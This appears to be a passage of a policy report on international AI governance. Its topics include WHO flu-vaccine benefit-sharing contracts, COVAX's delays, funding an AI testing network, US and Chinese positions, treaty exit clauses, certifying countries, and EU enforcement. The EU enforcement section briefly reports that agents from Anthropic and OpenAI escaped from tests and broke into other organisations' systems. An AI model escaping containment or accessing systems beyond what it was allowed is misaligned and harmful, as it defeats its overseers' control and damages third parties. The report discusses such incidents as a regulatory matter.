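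The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel published its second thematic brief, on building AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel says a country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. It should choose according to the problem, its resources and its priorities. All three options require data, suitable computing, skilled people and institutions that can put the results to use.

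The Panel thinks local data is the most reusable investment countries can make, and the one that now gets the least money. It says countries can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing power and carefully selected local data. Data might cost more than computing power. As a rough example, renting 64 chips for two weeks at $2 an hour each costs about $43,000, while paying 50 speakers of a language $1,000 a month each for half a year to write, record and check examples costs $300,000. When a better open model came out, the country could reuse the speakers' work but would have to rent chips again.

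This advice is good news for a ministry that wants a crop-disease adviser in a local language. It also weakens the case for spending scarce aid money on subscriptions to the newest models. The Panel also says countries can avoid many AI risks this way while preparing to share in the benefits. That seems right for risks that come from a country's own use of AI, such as dependence on one foreign supplier. The approach doesn't protect a country from other people's use of frontier models, so the Panel also wants effective safeguards on those models before and during their use.

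The advice also depends on companies continuing to release good open models. A developer that stopped releasing them would harm countries following this advice more than one that cancelled a training course. A global body could therefore keep copies of suitable open models in case their developers withdraw them.

### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

Governments have one long-running arrangement in which companies owe benefits to the rest of the world under contract. For decades, countries sent flu viruses to the World Health Organization's laboratory network without asking for anything in return. Then, in 2007, Indonesia withheld its H5N1 bird flu samples. Indonesia and many other developing countries thought it unfair that they supplied viruses promptly and for free but had no assurance of getting the resulting vaccines (Hampton, 2023, *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*).

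After four years of talks, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. The Framework itself isn't binding, but the contracts that WHO signs under it are. They work like this:

1. A country finds a flu virus that could cause a pandemic and sends a sample to WHO's laboratory network.
2. The network may pass the virus to a vaccine maker or a university. A public online register records the transfer, and a notice with the shipment tells the recipient that it must sign a contract with WHO.
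3. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six promises. It can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price. It can donate or reserve antivirals. It can also license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, with affordable royalties or none.
4. If a pandemic begins, WHO collects its share and distributes it.

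WHO's published standard text allows the parties to negotiate a vaccine share between 5 and 20 percent and sends unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. The share applies to "real time" production, so WHO wouldn't have to wait until richer customers had enough. A company that makes 50 million doses a month and has promised to donate 10 percent would hand over 5 million every month.

Companies also pay in cash. Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the laboratory network together owe half its running costs every year, whether or not they have received a pandemic virus. WHO asks for $28 million a year, roughly half of the network's 2010 cost of about $56.5 million. It identifies the payers through a yearly questionnaire and divides the bill based on each company's "nature and capacities", according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The money pays for preparations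 in individual countries, a reserve for the next pandemic, and the staff who run the scheme. Between January 2022 and June 2023, for example, WHO supported laboratory training in 83 countries.

### How well the flu contracts work

By the scheme's fifteenth anniversary, companies had paid $350 million and WHO had signed more than 100 contracts. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* estimates that the contracts secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, along with 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to 5 million courses of antivirals.

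Nearly all the vaccine depends on a small number of the contracts, because most are with research institutions, which only have to consider offering something. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists an earlier count of 15 contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of diagnostic tests, and 76 with universities and other research institutions. Of those 76 institutions, 29 had offered something, mostly training.

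WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023), a progress report, shows that only 44 percent of the 32 known makers of vaccines and antivirals had signed by 2022. Hampton thinks WHO has been a weaker negotiator than governments expected and has never secured enough commitments. Hampton also reports that all the major flu vaccine makers have signed, so the missing companies matter less than the percentage suggests. But the total is still small. In 2023 WHO put its share at more than 420 million doses, or about one for every 20 people in the world.

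Companies often pay late. WHO received only 52 percent of the 2022 contribution in the year it sent the invoices, though it eventually collected 97 percent or more for most earlier years. The contribution also stayed at $28 million between 2012 and 2026, while prices in the United States rose by around 40 percent, although the Framework says it should change with the network's costs. In 2023, WHO's advisers discussed revising both the amount and the way companies divide it.

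The most serious criticism is that the contracts cover physical samples but not the viruses' genetic sequences. Scientists post sequences in online databases, and a company that designs a vaccine from one may never need the sample or the contract. A 2019 amendment covered some indirect uses of the samples but left out the sequences. As Hampton acknowledges, companies that have already signed remain bound even if they switch to sequences, so the gap mainly benefits companies that have not yet signed. Hampton concludes that global health bodies should stop trading samples for benefits altogether. That goes too far while nobody has a better scheme ready, but the contracts have never been tested in a pandemic. The last flu pandemic was in 2009, and a government short of vaccine could still stop a factory from exporting WHO's share.

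AI developers need text, speech and expert judgement from around the world, which countries can also offer in trade. But developers can already train on whatever people have put online without a deal. Countries would have more to bargain with if they offered things that aren't online yet, such as recordings of rarely written languages or local doctors' tests of a model's medical advice.

### Why COVAX fell behind

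COVAX, the programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had to make its deals after the pandemic began. Gavi, WHO and CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, set it up in 2020, and UNICEF handled much of the delivery. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate about a fifth of the people in each participating country. It did not deliver its billionth dose until mid-January 2022. By then, fewer than 10 percent of people in low-income countries had received a dose from any source, compared with more than 70 percent in rich countries.

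Rich countries had signed contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money, so they were ahead of it in the queue. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, during a severe wave of infections, India stopped most vaccine exports and didn't resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Donations from rich countries filled part of the gap, but many of the doses were close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason. Once supply improved in 2022, the main obstacles were shortages of refrigerators and health workers, and people's doubts about the vaccines.

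COVAX still delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in the lower-income ones. It failed mainly on timing, and in a pandemic a dose that arrives a year late may do very little good.

Promised future shares have since grown. The pandemic agreement governments adopted in May 2025 sets a target of 20 percent of real-time production. The Independent Panel (2025), a group first convened to review the world's response to COVID-19, welcomes this but argues that after deep aid cuts, regions need to develop and manufacture their own medical supplies. The Bridgetown proposal for regional computing pools is based on similar reasoning.

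The main lesson of COVAX for AI is to negotiate early. A country that starts negotiating for defensive tools after a wave of AI-assisted attacks will be behind the developer's largest customers in line. A contract signed earlier could reserve, say, 5 percent of a developer's emergency support staff and computing power for countries without their own response teams. The buyer should also sign with developers in more than one home state and keep an open model ready, so that a single export ban can't end the arrangement.

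### Applying the flu rule to AI testing

Suppose 20 countries set up a network that costs $60 million a year. Half the money pays for testing models in local languages and settings, and half for training people and collecting language data. If frontier developers paid 50 percent of the cost, as flu companies do, they would together owe $30 million. The table divides that among five developers in proportion to their AI revenue, using invented revenue figures.

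| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Payment | Part of the network's budget (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $12 million | 20% |
| B | $50 billion | $10 million | 17% |
| C | $30 billion | $6 million | 10% |
| D | $8 billion | $1.6 million | 3% |
| E | $2 billion | $0.4 million | 1% |
| Total | $150 billion | $30 million | 50% |

Every developer pays 0.02 percent of its revenue, or $200 for each million dollars. None could seriously claim to be unable to afford this. But these payments only cover the cost of a service. Spreading AI's profits around the world would take a far higher rate and probably a treaty, like the one that provides for sharing revenue from seabed mining.

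Revenue is an imperfect basis for dividing the bill. A company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising business, and would have a reason to keep that figure low. Developer E might give its models away and earn little, although testing them costs as much as testing A's. The network could charge each developer a flat $1 million and divide the remaining $25 million by revenue. E would then pay about $1.3 million and A $11 million.

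Getting developers to pay at all would be harder than dividing the bill. Flu companies need the network's viruses to make their products, but AI developers can train models without a testing network in Nairobi, so governments would have to pressure them to pay. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets, and governments could require them to pay a testing fee as well.

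The flu rule is also riskier for a body that tests AI, because the AI network would be judging its funders' products. WHO's laboratories mostly study viruses, so a vaccine maker has little reason to want a different result. If the network found that A's model gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, and A's next payment didn't arrive, the network would lose a fifth of its budget. Its director would remember that when choosing what to test next, even if A had made no threat. Even if no developer withheld money on purpose, the network would be $14.4 million short at the end of the year if developers paid as slowly as flu companies did in 2022.

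WHO's arrangements offer some protection. Its director-general decides how to spend the companies' money, on the advice of 18 experts from all regions. Companies can give the group their views but have no seat on it. The AI network could add a reserve that covers six months of costs, and pay for testing only with governments' money and for training only with companies' money. A dispute with A would then threaten courses and language projects but not the tests. The network, and especially the countries with students on the courses, would still have a strong reason to keep A happy. Half the budget is also far too much for a body that judges companies to take from them if governments can be persuaded to pay a larger share.

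## Working when the companies' home governments object

A developer's home government can stop it from paying for a testing network, giving the network access to its unreleased models or reporting every accident, even if the developer has agreed to do so. The government can treat a model as a controlled export, insist on testing it before anyone abroad does, or order the company to keep an incident secret. Most frontier developers answer to the US or Chinese government, so these two governments can block most of what a global body might arrange with the companies.

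### The American position

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump dismissed international control over AI as a "globalist scheme". He gave three main reasons. ABC News quotes him as saying that the United States leads China "by a lot" and that he intends to keep it that way. He also said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Finally, he distrusts the people warning about AI, who he said are the same people who predicted disaster from global warming. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, points out that this comparison rests on a false claim that climate change is a hoax. Trump would rely on the Department of Justice to watch AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

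The worry about China is the most serious of these reasons. The United States could lose its lead if American companies obeyed a limit that Chinese companies evaded, and nobody can yet verify compliance well. But this worry is a poor reason to refuse a common form for incident reports, which would slow nobody down. The word "globalist" suggests that Trump objects to the forum as much as to the subject, and his later dealings with China support that reading.

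The US government rejects global control of AI but has tightened its own control over developers. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government's testers look for or what might trigger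 another order to withdraw a model.

Developers also have to consider how the White House will react to what they say. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name. Amodei addressed the Security Council anyway. Handing over a model is much riskier than giving a speech. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. If officials applied those rules to a model, a Kenyan evaluator working for the UN might need a licence to examine it in San Francisco.

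### The Chinese position

China's government says it wants more international governance of AI. After Trump visited in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to improve that governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

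A system that gives every state an equal voice suits China because it has many friends among developing countries. Programmes that build AI capacity abroad also create users for Chinese models and chips. These interests don't make China's offers insincere, just as OpenAI's hope of selling models doesn't disqualify its plan for a global forum.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is China's main institutional proposal. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025 in Shanghai, its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China said the organisation would help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, with particular attention to the Global South. It was still a proposal at the end of 2025. Xiong's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention it, perhaps only because Xi saw no point in raising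 it with Trump.

China's offers have so far given outsiders little access to its companies. None of the American and British institutes' testing agreements covers a Chinese developer. The Security Council invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to make statements in September, but Roytburg found it unclear on the day whether either would come. Chinese companies may also need permission to cooperate. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A UN testing unit is not a court or a law-enforcement agency, but a cautious company would probably still ask for approval first.

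A global body can therefore ask both governments which information their developers may give it, and how soon. If the Chinese organisation opens and persuades Chinese developers to share incident reports with its members, the UN should work with it. If it mostly distributes Chinese models, it will be a trade programme, which could still be useful to the countries that receive the models.

### Bargaining for narrow agreements

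The American and Chinese governments have agreed on more with each other than either has with the UN. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but they announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

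In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that competition over AI would not affect it. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Rivalry evidently doesn't rule out narrow agreements, though this one is easy to make because neither country has to open anything to inspection.

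The incident channel matters more for frontier developers, but it is still largely undefined. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements from both capitals. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident. An intermediary could offer both sides the OECD's existing definition. The channel also does not help other countries if the two governments inform only each other. If an American AI agent damaged a port in Kenya, for example, Washington could tell Beijing without telling Kenya. A global body could ask the two governments to warn any affected country within 24 hours of using the channel.

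It could also ask each home state for a standing permission, a short written list of what developers may share without asking each time. The list might include incident notices without attack methods, test results for models already on sale, and visits by named evaluators. For anything else, the government would have ten working days to answer. This would save officials work and protect a willing company from an unexpected objection. Such a list would formally recognise a home state's veto, but the events of June showed that the veto exists even without that recognition.

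When American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. A body that prepares such talks could start by agreeing with both governments on who will attend.

Evidence that bargaining works would include a test message sent overnight that gets an answer within hours, a warning that reaches a third country before its press reports the news, and a developer that shares information under the standing permission without being penalized. The number of meetings wouldn't show this. If nobody uses the channel for a year, even for an exercise, it is mostly a formality.

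### How a way out affects who joins

Governments are more willing to accept limits under an agreement if they can leave it. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this matters especially for AI, because a government's view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. A government that can't leave lawfully may refuse to join, or join and cheat. But an easy exit also makes every other member's promise less reliable.

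Finke compares eight treaties and finds that none specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would end. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early, and five of them illustrate how much early withdrawal can vary.

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
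| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members don't recognise it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left, although the Soviet Union cheated |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

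Finke recommends that a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI require four months' notice before a member can exceed the limit. The reasoning concerns a country outside the treaty that suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gives notice when the outsider starts building can exceed the limit when the outsider finishes. If the treaty required a year's notice, the member would have to wait another eight months and might well break the treaty instead.

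But a very short notice period would let a member prepare a data centre quietly, give a week's notice and start training while the others still had months of construction ahead. The notice period should therefore be close to the time it takes to build a data centre, and members should revise it as that time changes. Finke's calculation also depends on members discovering the outsider's data centre at once. If they discover it two months late, they will be two months behind.

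Finke would end the first phase after five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit, and members would then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years, or let it end. Nobody can dispute whether a fixed date has arrived, but companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race. Finke accepts this weakness because nobody can yet write good conditions for lifting a limit.

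Finke assumes that China and all NATO members, including the United States, have already agreed to a limit, which is far from the politics of 2026. But the argument about notice of withdrawal also applies to smaller agreements. If a country leaves an incident-reporting scheme, the others lose some information but no competitive advantage, so 30 days' notice would be enough. An easy exit might persuade the United States to try such a scheme.

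### Britain's year at the G20

The G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China, the EU and the African Union, is an obvious place to negotiate a narrow agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet at its Miami summit in mid-December 2026, and Britain will hold the presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026).

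Britain has one of the best testing institutes, and Google DeepMind is based in London, though it is American-owned. Britain also did not join the national leaders' Call in September, which may make it easier for Washington to accept as a broker. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China can block any text, and 174 of the UN's 193 members have no seat of their own in the group.

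Burnham would do best to aim for something small, such as a shared definition of an incident, a list of officials to call, and a common form for standing permissions. The Global Dialogue could then offer the text to everyone else. By the middle of 2027, American and Chinese officials should be negotiating the wording of a draft. If the leaders' final statement only "notes" the importance of AI safety, the effort will have failed.

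### Certifying countries instead of companies

If home states won't bargain, other countries can make their markets conditional on good rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a scheme for this around a new International AI Organization. It would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies:

1. Countries agree on minimum safety rules.
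2. Each country puts the rules into law. One version would require licences for models above a computing threshold, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits each country, checking both its laws and whether its regulator enforces them, and certifies those that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling them chips.

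The scheme protects trade secrets better than international inspection would, because a developer shows its training methods only to its own national regulator. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies there. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ operations as an example of a computing threshold, though they expected the threshold to change. That is a hundredth of California's figure and would now cover many models well behind the frontier.

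Aviation already works somewhat like this. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how countries oversee their airlines but can't ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country doesn't meet ICAO's standards, and China and the EU have related rules. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the biggest markets therefore has a strong reason to improve its oversight.

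Trager and colleagues would go further and take away the certificate of any country that failed to enforce the import and export rules. Normally each government hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Here, punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid it. But the scheme could unravel if an important market left.

Suppose a developer earns $8 billion a year in certified countries, and obeying the rules costs it $3 billion. It will obey, and press its government to qualify. If the largest certified market, worth $4 billion, leaves, obeying is still just worthwhile. If another market worth $1.5 billion follows, the remaining $2.5 billion no longer covers the cost, and the developer will be better off abandoning the remaining certified markets.

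The largest weakness is that the United States, the market others fear losing in aviation, is the main supplier in AI. Countries that shut out uncertified American models would lose some of the best tools available and could face retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. Tracing AI through a supply chain would also be hard, because programmers almost everywhere use it to write code.

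A coalition could begin by publishing audits, without banning imports. Being listed by the Financial Action Task Force for weak controls on money laundering hurts a country partly because banks become wary of it. Certification would be working if a country with real AI companies failed an audit, changed its law and then passed. If all the founding countries pass on the first attempt, the audits are probably too easy.

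### What the EU can already enforce

The EU can use access to its market to regulate AI developers without waiting for a new organisation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers also apply to companies that never signed the EU's Code of Practice.

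The first big test may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

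Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't apply to these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can say they meant to run closed tests, and the Commission can answer that the agents were attacking real computers. A ruling for the companies would leave a large gap in the law, because some of the most dangerous moments may come before a model has any customers.

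The EU also can't exempt a company from its home government's laws. If the Commission demanded records about an unreleased model and the US government forbade their export, the developer would have to disobey one of them. A European fine is expensive, but deliberately breaking American export law can lead to prison, so the company would most likely obey the US government and dispute the Commission's demand. A developer could also launch its best models late in Europe, or not at all.

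European enforcement would be helping the rest of the world if an investigation led a developer to change its tests everywhere. There is a precedent in privacy, where Trager and colleagues note that EU law influenced company policies and regulation in at least 120 countries. A global body could ask the European Commission to publish what each company agreed to fix, so that a regulator in Jakarta or Lagos could demand the same fixes. It would be a bad sign if the Commission dropped a strong case during a trade dispute.

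### The mining company that found another regulator

The International Seabed Authority shows what can happen when a company is able to bypass a global body. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind. The Authority manages them for about 170 members. A company that wants to explore needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a member state, which must have laws that make the company keep its contract. A company from a rich country typically also has to survey enough seabed for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of that area for developing countries.

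The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, spent more than a decade in this system. Its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, explored the Pacific for nodules, which are potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt and other metals. Commercial mining needed further rules, and the Authority's members repeatedly failed to agree on them. In 2021 Nauru triggered a two-year deadline for finishing the rules, and the members missed it in July 2023.

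In March 2025 the company said it would seek permission from the United States instead. The US never ratified the Convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company applied five days later. The Authority's secretary-general objected, and in July its council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 the US agency in charge combined the applications for exploration and mining into one process. The company, which had not yet received a permit, promptly filed a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres, more than twice the mining area it had first requested.

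The Authority could do little directly, because its power depended on the company having no other way to get mining rights. Its members have more influence. The Convention bars them from recognising mining claims made outside the system, and the company needs ships, processing plants and buyers, many of them in member countries. An AI body would likewise have to look beyond the developer to the data centres, equipment makers and customers that the developer depends on. Countries other than the United States also have influence over the chip industry. For example, a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

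Many members had good environmental reasons not to hurry, but each missed deadline also strengthened the company's argument that the global system didn't work. An AI body that takes five years to agree on a test will face the same complaint. It should also collect early whatever developers owe it. If a developer must deliver test results every quarter, the body will still have the earlier results if the developer leaves in the third year.

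American developers are in a stronger position than The Metals Company was because they are already based in a more welcoming country and don't need to find one.

### Middle powers that build their own models

Countries that can't influence foreign developers could try to depend on them less. At the General Assembly in September, Macron proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build open-source frontier models together, so that none becomes a vassal of a great power, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also wants every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses.

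Partner countries could afford the computing for one model. At $2 per chip per hour, running 100,000 chips for the 29 days it takes to reach California's threshold would cost about $140 million. A training run ten times larger would cost $1.4 billion, or $70 million for each of 20 countries. Staff, data and failed experiments could easily cost more than the final run, and the partners would have to pay again for the next model.

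Chips are a bigger problem than money. Most of the best ones are American designs, so the US government could delay a project it disliked. Airbus is a partly encouraging precedent. European governments backed it from 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and its first airliner used American engines. But it didn't deliver more planes than Boeing until 2003, and AI moves much faster than aviation. A partnership that took even five years to catch up might no longer have a reason to exist.

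The plan could also make the world less safe. It would add another competitor to the race to develop frontier AI, and Macron acknowledged that France intends to take part in that race. The partners could not withdraw an open-source model after publishing its weights, so they would need to test each model before deciding whether to publish them. If they withheld the weights, some members would complain that they had paid for an open model and received a closed one.

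The main attraction for a global body is that these home states would want to cooperate. The partners could let UN evaluators examine a large model from the first day of training, which no American or Chinese developer is likely to allow soon. The evaluators would learn how to inspect a model during training, and other developers could see whether inspection slows the work or leaks secrets. This would be valuable even if the model were a year behind the frontier.

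A cheaper version would pool money for auditing first. Twenty countries paying $5 million each would have $100 million a year, enough for a serious testing institute that also negotiates for all of them when they buy AI. The institute would be easier to start than a frontier model and harder for Washington to block. The partnership will be real once members have signed multi-year budgets and received chips, and once independent testers find that its models' performance is staying within a fixed margin of the best ones. If each government announces the partnership and then spends the money on its national champion, the members will have 20 weak models and no more bargaining power than before.
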